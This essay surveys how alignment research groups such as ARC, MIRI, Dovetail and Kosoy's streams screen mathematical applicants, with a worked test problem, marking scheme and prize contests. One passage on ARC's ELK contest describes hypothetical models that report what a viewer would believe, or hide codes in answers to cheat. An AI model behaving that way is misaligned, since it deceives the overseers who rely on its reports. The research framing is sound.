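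*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of two weeks at ARC, shows how much the work there had changed since 2022. The physicist had known ARC mainly for ELK, which made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on real models. Now ARC was trying to beat sampling, and the problems were "astonishingly concrete". People spent their days at a whiteboard arguing about combinatorics. The visitor joined in easily because ARC picked small projects that suited someone trained in statistical physics. There was no screening for the visit. Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, made the invitation over pizza after a talk at Yale.

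ARC describes the mathematics it needs most precisely in its 2026 listing with MATS. Fellows must have mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of "a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university". The degree itself can be from elsewhere, and ARC doesn't specify a ranking. Fellows must also communicate well about technical topics, take an interest in ARC's wider agenda, and be open to a full-time job there by September 2027. Knowledge of machine learning theory or theoretical computer science is an optional extra.

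ARC states such a moderate level, even though its work is more mathematical than ever, partly because the level is for a fellowship rather than a job, and each fellow has a mentor for one to three hours a week. The research has also become easier to delegate. In 2022 a recruit had to help two people invent a research programme, whereas a mentor today can give a fellow a definite task, such as designing an algorithm that estimates a network's average output or finding a counterexample to someone else's algorithm. The mentors, who include people with doctorates in set theory and computational complexity, can supply the experience that the fellow lacks.

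### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy's requirement has changed little in four years. In April 2022 she advertised for a researcher to work with her on the learning-theoretic agenda, employed by the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity on whose board she sat. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* required candidates to have a track record in mathematical research, "including proving non-trivial original theorems". She expected the typical candidate to have a doctorate in theoretical computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics but didn't require one.

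The job explains much of the rule. The new researcher would choose among the agenda's open problems, or propose others, and get results with "minimal or no guidance". One problem was to develop a theory of "antitraining", which means preventing an AI system from learning some subjects while it learns others. Before proving anything about this, the researcher has to define what it means for a system not to have learned a subject. Someone doing that alone needs to be good at both formalising and proving, and has nobody nearby to catch mistakes. Finished theorems are reasonable evidence of both abilities.

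Researchers with strong track records can be expensive to hire. When a reader asked Kosoy whom she would pick if she could have anyone, she suggested Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both prominent computer science professors. The position paid $60,000 to $180,000, depending on track record. Another reader replied that both professors probably already earned more than that and had tenure and excellent graduate students.

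A student with a mathematics degree, partway through a master's in computer science, asked whether the rule applied to people still studying. ALTER replied that this position needed people "already able to contribute at a very high level", but offered to discuss financial support or training for anyone who wanted to find out whether they could reach that level.

For Kosoy's winter 2023 stream, MATS used softer wording, listing "proving difficult original theorems" among the things that ideal candidates should have. Applicants also had to answer a set of mathematical problems. After the deadline, one applicant asked on a forum how to approach them. The applicant could put together tedious proofs for the first and third questions, but these gave little general insight, and they had found no method for the second. They wondered what knowledge or skill the questions were supposed to test. This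 is only one person's account, but the problems sound harder than ARC's puzzles. They also let people without publications show that they could prove things, which a rule about past theorems doesn't.

In 2026 Kosoy is mentoring for the PIBBSS summer fellowship, which also places newcomers with alignment researchers. For her applicants, experience of proving non-trivial original theorems is "necessary" again. She says that a strong candidate would have at least one publication, preprint or comparable work, and that applicants are typically doctoral students or postdocs.

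The rule is harder to justify here by the work fellows do. A typical fellow will choose a project from Kosoy's list and write a more detailed or rigorous explanation of an existing idea, "possibly proving some basic mathematical results" along the way. A good graduate student who has never proved anything new could probably do that. The rule makes more sense if Kosoy is also looking for future colleagues, and she says that exceptional fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL. But ARC also recruits from its stream, and it asks for less. Much of the difference seems to be how much each group is prepared to teach. Kosoy's MATS fellows had one group video call a week, plus written feedback and a shared chat.

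Her rule also covers very few places. Kosoy's appeal for money to hire CORAL's third researcher raised nothing on the funding site Manifund.

### MIRI's workshops

During its mathematical period, MIRI didn't want researchers to apply for jobs. In 2014 it announced that it was seeking mathematicians, "as always", and told them to apply to a research workshop instead.

Malo Bourgon, who worked at MIRI at the time, later described the whole route as "progressive engagement". A newcomer would pick the most interesting problem in MIRI's research guide and read a textbook on the relevant mathematics alongside it. They might also post ideas on a research forum or join a MIRIx workshop, a local study or research group that anyone could run at home at MIRI's expense. The next step was a MIRI workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, with flights paid. If that went well, the person could do some contract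 research, and a full-time job might follow.

Bourgon said that MIRI wanted people with strong talent in mathematics or other quantitative subjects and an interest in its problems. An academic career helped because it taught people more mathematics, but it "absolutely" wasn't necessary. The sign to look for was that someone could come to understand one particular problem in the guide or, better still, contribute a new idea about it.

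Few work tests are better than this, because the applicant does the actual job. The workshops also produced research, including work by Patrick LaVictoire and others on programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. But the process took a lot of the applicant's time and had no fixed standard that applicants could know they had met. It also favoured people who already liked MIRI's problems enough to study them unpaid.

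By 2019 MIRI had a more conventional application process, at least for programmers. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes in detail how he went through it. He had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, and applied after Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI recruiter, publicly encouraged software engineers to do so. Arthur wanted a programming internship rather than a theory post, but his case shows what can happen when a mathematically trained outsider applies.

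He first took an online quiz, which he found extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second of which was technical. The researcher asked him to design a data structure. He gave a correct answer and knew that its worst-case running time was logarithmic, but couldn't prove it. After the call he realised that the proof was extremely easy. MIRI still continued the process and paid him to spend 14 hours over two days on a programming task. Two hours of this work earned him more than a day of a French doctoral salary. MIRI also flew him to California for AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop lasting several days that it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality.

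Most of the roughly 20 participants weren't there for a job. The exercises encouraged people to talk openly about their feelings and to work on a real personal problem. Arthur's main problem was that he needed a salary, and the staff helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. He said repeatedly that he wasn't convinced the risk from AI was as high as the staff believed. One staff member told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. Half a week after the workshop, MIRI turned him down.

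Shlegeris replied publicly that Arthur was "a really smart, good programmer" who had done well on the two-day task. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur didn't have enough background in AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but thought the gamble worthwhile, and he concluded at the workshop that his guess was right. Arthur suspected that his own scepticism had also counted against him. On either account, Arthur passed every technical stage, and MIRI rejected him for something he had mentioned in his first call. To learn what a group selects for, one has to find out at which stage it rejects applicants, and this may not be the stage with the hardest questions.

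### Research experience instead of theorems

Timaeus is a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory is a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn when many different settings of their internal numbers can produce the same behaviour. In MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, the two Timaeus mentors set different requirements for theoretical and experimental work. Applicants interested in theory should have research experience in a field like mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Those interested in experiments need research experience in any field and some machine learning engineering. By default the mentors look for publications.

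They don't expect applicants to know singular learning theory already, but ask those who pass the first round to read up on it. That fits Rohin Shah's view that mathematical thinking matters more than mathematical knowledge. The requirement for theorists comes close to Kosoy's, but it would admit a physicist who had published good calculations and never proved a theorem. Murfet was a professional mathematician until 2025, so he presumably knows what he gives up by not requiring proofs.

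For its own research posts in 2026, Timaeus looked for people with distinct profiles. An "experimentalist", for example, needed enough theory to follow the direction of the research and would contribute mainly by running experiments quickly. This applies the claim that some members of a team can prove things while others need only understand them well enough to be useful.

In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team set up Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, nobody who still needs substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, which they say they would regret. The policy excludes brilliant 22-year-olds whether they trained in mathematics or philosophy.

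Resolution does, however, welcome experienced philosophers. A suitable candidate for its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* role might have a doctorate in philosophy, cognitive science, psychology, mathematics or machine learning, or a record of rigorous research. Resolution is large enough to have members who work mainly on concepts.

Simplex, a research team at the Astera Institute, studies how neural networks represent the world. Astera Institute's *Research Scientist* requires depth in at least one quantitative field, which can be mathematics, neuroscience or machine learning. Applicants must be able to do rigorous mathematics and "get their hands dirty with real models and data". A doctorate is nice to have but not required.

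### Dovetail's paid proposal

Dovetail is a small agent foundations group. Its research is entirely mathematical, but it has no mathematics test for applicants. It began in 2024 with an independent researcher's advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations*. The researcher claimed to know roughly as much mathematics as a second-year graduate student and warned applicants that they might know more.

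Applicants first had a 20-minute conversation, then an hour-long interview in which both sides came up with possible projects. After thinking and reading on their own, applicants wrote a detailed proposal. The researcher paid them $200 for it and suggested spending four to eight hours on it. They then discussed the proposal with the researcher in another hour-long interview. The process took about as long as ARC's 2023 process, but applicants spent most of the time choosing a problem and working out how to approach it, which a three-hour set of puzzles doesn't measure.

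Most of the rejections came before the interview. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, 14 people applied, four got an interview and three got a place. Some of the unsuccessful applicants had interests too far from the group's, or seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. Some knew too little mathematics, while others knew so much, or were so far into their careers, that the researcher couldn't help them. Nobody else in this field seems to mention an upper limit, though every mentor must have one.

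The first three months produced explanatory posts and a few small results but no papers. The researcher blamed this partly on the slow pace of agent foundations research and partly on a lack of skill at leading such projects, so it is hard to tell whether the screen picked the right people.

Dovetail (2025) used funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to grow to two leaders, and planned for a group of four to six others. It welcomed anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdocs, as long as they were ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics. The leaders had met many undergraduates who were ready, all of them keen on mathematics and well ahead of their coursework. They required no other particular knowledge, since "no one is an expert in agent foundations", and summed up what they wanted as mathematical maturity. Some of the suggested projects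 had a clear target, such as extending a known theorem from one time step to several. Another was to make progress on formalising "the fragility of value", which would first require deciding what theorem to prove.

Dovetail (2026) kept the same mathematical level and still pays applicants to write a proposal, now £200 for six to ten hours of work. It decides after reading the proposal. However, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) described the group as seeking "strong mathematical research ability" when it passed on the advertisement in its bulletin. An undergraduate who saw only the bulletin could easily have concluded that they were not qualified for the fellowship.

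### Two MATS mentors who weigh clear thinking

Richard Ngo previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI, and now studies how groups of agents can combine into larger ones. His stream in the autumn 2026 MATS listing has "no required qualifications". He wants people who can think very clearly and curiously, and is open to many ways of showing it. An undated MATS listing, *Richard Ngo*, gives clarity of reasoning as his main criterion but calls the work "mainly suited for people with strong mathematical backgrounds". The two listings are compatible, because Ngo can expect most of his good applicants to be mathematical without rejecting anyone who isn't for that reason.

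Applicants reach Ngo only after a central review. They submit a general application, apply to individual streams and complete an evaluation specific to their track. Those who pass the review may face further evaluations and interviews from the streams. Across the theory track, MATS treats fluency with formal reasoning as essential, whether in proofs, probability or something analogous. It cares less about background than about a "demonstrated ability to do hard formal work", preferably in writing it can read. If the central reviewers apply that standard strictly, they will reject excellent thinkers with no mathematics whom a mentor would have accepted.

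The MATS listing *Abram Demski* gives the ability to read and write proofs as "Essential", along with some fluency in probability and in expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Yet Demski would also consider a philosopher with almost no mathematics, so the proof requirement isn't really strict, though it may well deter conscientious philosophers from applying.

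### How many groups insist on original theorems

The main requirements and screens are as follows. "None listed" means that the group advertised no such stage, though it may have had one.

| Group | Year | Mathematics required | Test | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, staff and interns | 2022 | No set level | None listed; two-hour interview | Day on site, longer trial where possible |
| ARC, staff and visitors | 2023 | No set level; greater need for a strong theoretical background | Three-hour take-home puzzles | Phone call, day on site, often a visit of one to three months |
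| ARC, visitors | 2026 | No set level; most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background | None listed | Ten-week visit, then possibly a permanent post |
| ARC, MATS stream | 2026 | Level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | MATS track evaluation | Any stream evaluation, interview |
| Kosoy, ALTER post | 2022 | Non-trivial original theorems | None listed | None listed |
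| Kosoy, MATS stream | 2023 | Difficult original theorems, for "ideal" candidates | Mathematical problems | None listed |
| Kosoy, PIBBSS | 2026 | Non-trivial original theorems | None listed | Possible fellowship at CORAL |
| MIRI | 2014 | Strong mathematical talent | None listed | Research workshop, contract work, full-time post |
| Timaeus, MATS stream (theory) | 2025 | Research experience in a relevant field | None listed | Background reading after the first round |
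| Dovetail | 2026 | Ready for research at graduate level | Paid project proposal, after two interviews | Decision on the proposal |
| Ngo, MATS stream | 2026 | None for the stream; formal fluency for the track | MATS track evaluation | Any stream evaluation, interview |

Demski's stream, Resolution and Simplex bring the total to nine groups or mentors. Only Kosoy has made original theorems a condition of entry. Timaeus (for theorists) and Resolution want research experience, which needn't include a theorem. The other six ask for less, and none of the nine claims that only research-level mathematicians can contribute to alignment theory.

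The count makes entry look easier for non-mathematicians than it is. Eight of the nine ask for either serious quantitative ability or a research record, and Ngo's applicants have to get through a track that requires serious quantitative ability. With few places and many applicants, a group that advertises for strong undergraduates can also end up admitting only research mathematicians. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that the published rules generally demand original theorems, but they could still be right about who gets in.

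Written mathematics tests are rarer than the field's reputation suggests. Only ARC in 2023 and Kosoy in her 2023 stream advertised one of their own, and ARC's was a set of puzzles that it didn't describe as proofs. MATS's track evaluation may also contain mathematics. Everyone else relied on some mix of past work, conversation and a trial.

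## Building and marking a proof-based test

A group designing a written test must decide what the problems should ask for, how much time to allow, what knowledge to assume, and how to mark partly correct answers. These decisions largely determine which kind of mathematical ability the test measures.

### What the problems should ask for

Proving is the easiest to test of the four steps in theory work. The setter states something true, the applicant tries to prove it, and the marker looks for gaps. But researchers are rarely given a true statement to prove, so a test of proving alone leaves out much of what they do.

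A setter can test formalising by giving applicants a vague sentence and asking for a precise version that is true. Several versions may be right, so marking takes longer and needs a more skilled marker. Choosing and judging are even harder to test. Researchers disagree about which problems matter, and a marker will be tempted to give the best marks to applicants who share the marker's opinions.

In 2022, one MATS stream tested applicants' judgement. Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares asked them to pick a proposal for aligning AI, explain how two or three of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments for doom applied to it, and say whether those arguments were valid. Applicants could instead describe how they would use an infinitely fast computer to build an AI that would make as much diamond as possible. Diamond stood in for human values, which are much harder to define. Applicants had to write down every difficulty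 they noticed and explain why their failed ideas didn't work. Neither question requires proving a theorem, and both test things that a set of puzzles would miss.

The questions were also open problems, and few people answered them. Hebbar received around 15 answers, according to AI Safety at UCLA, a student group that later set the same questions for 15 people at a weekend workshop. The group estimated that the workshop "very roughly" doubled the number of people who had seriously engaged with the questions in the past year. Fifteen answers are few enough to read closely, but the difficulty probably put off some people the stream would have wanted.

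A closed problem, one whose solution the setter knows, is quicker to attempt and mark than an open one. But it favours anyone who has seen something similar, and the setter can't safely reuse it once a past applicant has posted the answer. An open problem is more like the job, but an able applicant can easily get nowhere in a weekend, which can look the same to a marker as a lack of ability. A reasonable compromise is a closed problem that ends by asking applicants to work out the right claim themselves.

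### Time limits and background knowledge

A time limit like ARC's three hours caps how long applicants spend on the test and makes their answers easier to compare. It also favours people who work fast, though speed matters little in research that takes months.

Without a time limit, a test favours people with free time. For its winter 2022 programme, MATS set only a deadline, warned that the questions could be "quite hard", and told applicants that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. That was useful advice, but it also encouraged people to spend as long as they could. Holden Karnofsky, who was then on ARC's board, later estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on entries for ARC's 2022 contest. Somebody with a full-time job and a small child probably can't spend that long.

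A setter can avoid the worst problems of both by allowing a week, stating a maximum number of hours, and choosing problems that most able people will finish in about half that maximum. The group has to trust applicants to keep to the limit. Paying them for their time, as Dovetail does for its proposals, would ease the burden on people who can't afford to work unpaid.

Background knowledge causes a similar problem. If a question depends on a formula from a probability course, someone who took the course last term may beat a better mathematician who took it ten years ago. The setter can print the formula in the question, since the group wants to know what applicants do with it. Testing knowledge can be reasonable if a fellow will need it from the first day, but then the group should name the subject in advance so that people can revise.

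Explaining everything can also take up much of a candidate's time. Karnofsky expected most people who tried the 2022 contest to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Reading long, difficult documents is part of research, but a setter who wants to test something else should keep the explanation short.

### A problem about two layers

The following invented problem is inspired by Wu and colleagues' work on estimating a network's average output without running samples through it. Each unit in the network receives a number x and outputs max(0, x), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

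The applicant gets one formula. If X is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of max(0, X) is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x.

- **(a)** A unit receives a standard normal number z. Find the mean of its output. If you estimated this mean from 10,000 samples, what would the standard error be?
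- **(b)** The output goes into a second unit of the same kind. A colleague estimates the second unit's mean output by treating its input as normal, with the correct mean and standard deviation. What estimate does this give, and is it right?
- **(c)** Now the second unit receives a weighted sum of the outputs of n first-layer units, each with its own independent standard normal input. The weights are fixed and their squares add up to 1. The colleague says that the error disappears as the layer gets wider. Find a case where this is false. Then state a precise version that is true, and say what you would have to prove.

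For part (a), μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the mean is φ(0), or 0.399. The mean of the output's square is 0.5, because half of the inputs become zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341, and the standard deviation is 0.584. Dividing by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.006.

In part (b), μ/σ is 0.683, and the colleague's estimate is

0.399 × 0.753 + 0.584 × 0.316 ≈ 0.485.

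The true answer is still 0.399, because the first unit never outputs a negative number and so the second unit changes nothing. The colleague's bell curve wrongly puts about a quarter of its probability below zero. The second unit turns those negative values into zeros, which raises the average. The error of 0.086 is more than a fifth of the true value, and averaging about 50 samples would typically do as well.

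A simple counterexample to part (c) gives one first-layer unit a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. The error is then still 0.086, even if the layer has a million units.

A correct version is that the error tends to zero if the largest weight, ignoring signs, tends to zero as n grows. No single unit then dominates the sum, so by the central limit theorem the sum's distribution, measured from its mean, approaches a bell curve. But a distribution can approach a bell curve without its average approaching the bell curve's average, because of very rare, very large values. The applicant also has to prove that this doesn't happen here.

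Because max(0, x) never changes by more than x does, a standard refinement of the central limit theorem bounds the error by a constant times the sum of the cubes of the weights' absolute values. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so that sum is never more than the largest absolute weight. If all n weights have the same size, 1/√n, the error is at most a constant divided by √n. Even two units reduce the error. With weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, the true mean is 0.199 and the estimate is 0.233, an error of 0.033.

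With more layers, this becomes a research problem. Units in later layers draw on the same earlier units, so their inputs are no longer independent, and someone has to show that the dependence is weak enough. Wu and colleagues show that tracking cumulants up to order K in a random network gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. Treating each layer as jointly normal corresponds to K = 2. Their proofs cover polynomial activation functions, and their experiments with max(0, x) follow the predicted pattern.

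Wu and colleagues' work also shows why part (c) is worth asking. The method needs two corrections, which came from the theoretical analysis. When they removed these corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width, although the method still looked sensible.

Part (c) also needs the words "the weights are fixed", because without them an applicant could answer a much easier question. In the paper's random networks, the weights of the final layer are equally likely to be positive or negative, so averaging over the weights as well as the inputs immediately gives zero.

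### Marking two answers

The scheme below gives three separate scores, each out of 4.

| Score | How to earn the marks |
|---|---|
| Calculation | One mark each for the mean (0.399), the standard deviation (0.584), the standard error (0.006) and the colleague's estimate (0.485). A correct method earns its mark even if it starts from an earlier wrong number. |
| Counterexample | Two marks for showing that the true mean in (b) is still 0.399. Two for a wide layer whose error doesn't shrink. |
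| Formalisation | One mark each for keeping the weights fixed while the inputs vary, for a condition that rules out the counterexample, for saying exactly what "disappears" means, and for identifying the step that needs proof. |

Suppose Dara gets all four numbers right and gives 0.485 as the second unit's mean output, without asking whether that value is possible. For (c) she writes, "By the central limit theorem, the error tends to 0 as n tends to infinity." She scores 4 for calculation and 0 for the counterexample. "Tends to 0" is precise, so she gets 1 for formalisation, but she states no condition on the weights and doesn't see that anything is left to prove.

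Emil forgets to subtract the square of the mean when he calculates the variance. His standard deviation is 0.707, which makes his standard error 0.007 and the colleague's estimate 0.525. But he points out that the estimate must be wrong, because the second unit receives no negative numbers, and gives the answer as 0.399. In (c) he puts all the weight on one unit, then requires the largest of the fixed weights to shrink towards zero. He says one would have to prove the sum is close enough to normal for the averages to match. He writes only that the error "becomes negligible", which could mean several things. His scores are 3, 4 and 3.

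A marker who checked only the four numerical answers would give Dara 4 out of 4 and Emil 1. Under the scheme, Emil gets 10 marks and Dara gets 5. Emil looks like the better theorist, because arithmetic slips are easy to fix and he noticed that a plausible method gave an impossible result.

One should be careful about concluding much from this. Seeing the point of (b) is worth two marks, and whether someone sees it on a given afternoon is partly luck, so a real test needs several problems of this kind. The wording also matters. If (b) had asked only for the colleague's estimate, Dara's 0.485 would have been a complete answer. Asking "is it right?" is fairer, although it hints that something is wrong. (An AI model could answer the whole problem in seconds, so the scores mean less if applicants take the test unsupervised.)

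### Partial arguments and disagreeing markers

Experienced mathematicians often disagree about how many marks an imperfect proof deserves. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, professors marked the same seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores for five of the proofs varied by at least 3 points. The professors agreed on the most important features of a well-written proof, but they had to judge how serious each error was and what misunderstanding had caused it. If the pass mark is 7, a proof that gets 5 from one reader and 8 from another will pass or fail depending on who reads it.

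A detailed marking scheme probably helps. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, five experts with experience at Putnam or national olympiad level marked proofs from 0 to 7. Each problem had its own scheme, which listed the key steps and their marks. The experts used the scheme as a reference rather than a checklist, so they could credit unexpected approaches. Forty per cent of the solutions were marked by more than one expert, and the experts agreed on these over 90 per cent of the time.

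The same research gives a good reason not to mark answers as simply right or wrong. An expert gave one olympiad solution 6 out of 7 because it had only a minor slip. Right-or-wrong marking would have given it the same score as a blank page.

Those experts were marking competition problems, for which someone can list the key steps in advance. Markers of a formalisation question will probably disagree more, because it has more right and nearly right answers. Two people should mark such answers independently and then discuss any large differences.

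In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on an open problem, asking for training methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of the stolen diamond. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed all the counterexamples ARC had so far, and a proposal earned a prize if ARC had to think of a new one to defeat it. An entrant could therefore win without solving the problem, and a marker had something more definite to check than whether the proposal was promising.

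Some entrants proposed penalising a model if its answers change a lot when its internal picture of the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might repeatedly put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video and no viewer could notice. A model that reports the truth will give much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but a model that reports what a viewer would believe will suddenly change its answer.

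ARC's counterexample was that a model might represent the world internally in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can greatly change what it describes. An honest model would then look erratic, and the penalty would fall on it instead of on a dishonest one.

ARC also distinguished between weak and strong counterexamples. Some entrants proposed rewarding a model for answers that helped a second AI with a task. If the model could cheat by hiding a simple code in the wording of its answers, the proposal earned only an honourable mention. Entrants won a prize if they had blocked such codes and ARC had to find a more elaborate way for the model to cheat.

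A test needs a rule for vague proposals, or applicants can protect themselves by never saying anything definite. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepted a broad idea if the entrant also showed why the whole category must fail. Otherwise, the proposal had to be precise enough for ARC to know how to carry it out. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for its 2026 challenge asks entrants to label guesswork, and warns that unlabelled dubious claims will make the judges more sceptical about the rest. A marker of proofs could adopt the same rule. "I can't prove this step" should score higher than a false proof, because a colleague can work with an acknowledged gap but may waste a week on a false proof.

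### Telling applicants what counts

The applicant who was puzzled by Kosoy's 2023 problems had little guidance. The stream's page gave only a one-line instruction to answer them, and MATS didn't connect the problems with its list of what ideal candidates should have. The applicant's "tedious proofs" might have earned full marks if the marks were for correctness, but very few if they were for insight. Applicants had to guess which, and those who already know someone in the field are usually best at guessing.

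In 2022 an applicant to Hebbar and Soares's stream had to ask which questions were compulsory, because the question numbers in the instructions didn't match those on the page. One of the stream's organisers told MATS applicants that a file conversion had damaged the formatting. The applicant had guessed correctly, but others may not have.

In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited questions, "no matter how 'dumb' they are", and offered to look at rough outlines. ARC would then reply that a proposal qualified, might qualify if the entrant fixed a particular problem, was hard to understand, or was unlikely to be on track. Giving this feedback takes a lot of staff time, but it lets the group see how people respond to criticism, which matters in a colleague and can't be judged from a single written answer.

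An easier solution is to publish the marking scheme's headings with one marked answer to an old problem. Applicants who know that counterexamples earn marks will look for them, so the test will show less about who looks without being told. That seems a minor loss, since a new colleague would learn to look for them in the first week.

### Whether to reject on the score alone

Rejecting everyone below a fixed mark takes little effort, and it treats applicants from unknown universities the same as those with famous supervisors. A group with hundreds of applicants and two researchers may have no practical alternative.

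But two gates can both sound like reasonable ways to require mathematical ability and still select different people. A group that requires full marks for calculation will keep Dara and reject Emil, while a group that requires at least 2 out of 4 on each score will keep Emil and reject Dara.

The Alignment Research Center said that going without a prize in its 2022 contest was not "a consistent signal about the value of a proposal". It explained that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and that many submissions without a prize had interesting ideas. A group that uses similar judgements to reject applicants has the same problem, even if it reports those judgements as numbers.

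The most defensible pass mark is a low one that rejects only people who clearly can't follow or write a proof. A second marker should read any answer near the pass mark. For candidates who pass, the group can weigh the three scores alongside past work and an interview. A trial like ARC's ten-week visit gives much better information than any test, but it takes up a desk and a lot of a researcher's attention, so a group still needs a way to decide whom to invite.

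### Public problems as a search for talent

A group can publish a problem and see who does well, instead of testing people who apply. This reaches people who would never have applied, and nobody needs a CV to enter. ARC has done it three times, with very different problems.

The 2022 ELK contest was the closest to a recruitment exercise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran it while hiring, and wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

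The contest produced modest research results but was more useful for finding researchers, because someone who reaches ARC's ideas independently has shown that they can do ARC's kind of work. It deliberately rewarded such people by allowing prizes for promising ideas that ARC already had. However, it tested the ability to invent and attack proposals in prose, and winners didn't have to write a proof.

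In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two precisely stated questions. A table of correlations illustrates the first. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, because any lower value would be inconsistent with the other two. The center wanted a fast way to tell whether a large, partly filled table could be completed without such inconsistencies. A proof that no fast way exists, under an accepted assumption, would also count.

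Nobody fully solved either question. Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis they had posted as a comment, and one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to another known one.

ARC had hoped for an algorithm in which each extra decimal place of accuracy added only a little work. It guessed that a weaker result was possible, in which each extra place multiplied the work, and expected even that to be challenging. In January 2024, after the contest had closed, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions of the weaker kind.

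ARC had wanted its estimates to have a certain property in all cases, but the contest led it to decide that this was probably too hard to compute, and it relaxed the requirement. The contest was much less useful for testing people than for informing ARC's research. If every entrant fails to solve a problem, it is hard to tell which of them would make a good researcher, unless someone's partial progress stands out. The contest was also unlikely to find recruits among its winners, since Hazan, for one, was already a professor at Princeton.

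The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge is a larger version of the worked problem above. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed compute limit. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), scores the programs automatically by their squared error, so no marker has to judge a partial argument. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". This time ARC mainly wants better algorithms, and it lets entrants use AI as much as they like.

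Automatic scoring removes disagreements between markers, but it also rewards anything that lowers the error. In Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best programs tended to use variations of sampling, the approach that ARC was trying to beat. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which favours methods like Wu and colleagues'. They also banned many ways to do calculations that the official counter would miss, as listed in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Anyone who designs a test with a purely numerical score should expect to make similar changes.

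A score also doesn't show whether an entrant understands why the program works. ARC therefore added separate prizes for the best idea, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, which it awards at its discretion after reading entrants' explanations. Most entrants didn't write one. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than their own, nearly all with no public explanation. (A team could submit up to 50 programs a day, so there were far fewer people than submissions.) The survey concludes that "score prizes reward silence". A recruiter using the leaderboard would learn who had a good program, but often not whose idea it was or how they had found it.

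| Contest | What entrants submitted | Entries | Awards | Winners known to have joined ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | Training strategies, in prose | 197 proposals | $274,000 | Jacob Hilton |
| Matrix completion, 2023 | Algorithms or proofs | Number not announced | $1,500 in partial prizes | None |
| White-Box Estimation, 2026 | Programs, with optional explanations | At least 1,405 in Phase 1 | $150,000 on offer | None |

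The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $10,000 for a proposal by Hilton and $5,000 for one he wrote with Holly Mandel, out of $70,000 awarded in a round with 25 entrants. By the summer of 2023 he was one of three permanent members of ARC's theory team, and he later helped organise the 2026 challenge. ARC didn't say in its announcements whether the contest led to the job.

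## Whether test scores predict research performance

Jacob Hilton won prizes in ARC's 2022 contest and had a permanent post there by the following summer. His success is encouraging for anyone who wants to find researchers by setting them problems, but one case can't show that the contest picked the right people. That would require knowing how the other entrants would have done at ARC. Almost every attempt to check a selection test has this problem, because people who fail the test usually never do the job.

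### Measuring prediction

**Predictive validity** is how closely scores at selection track later performance. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that performance rises in a perfectly straight line with scores and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend.

If test scores and research performance both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better researcher 50 per cent of the time when the correlation between scores and performance is 0, 60 per cent when it is 0.3 and 67 per cent when it is 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.3 is useful to a group that can be selective. A group that takes the top tenth of applicants by score can expect its average recruit to do better than about 70 per cent of the applicants would have done.

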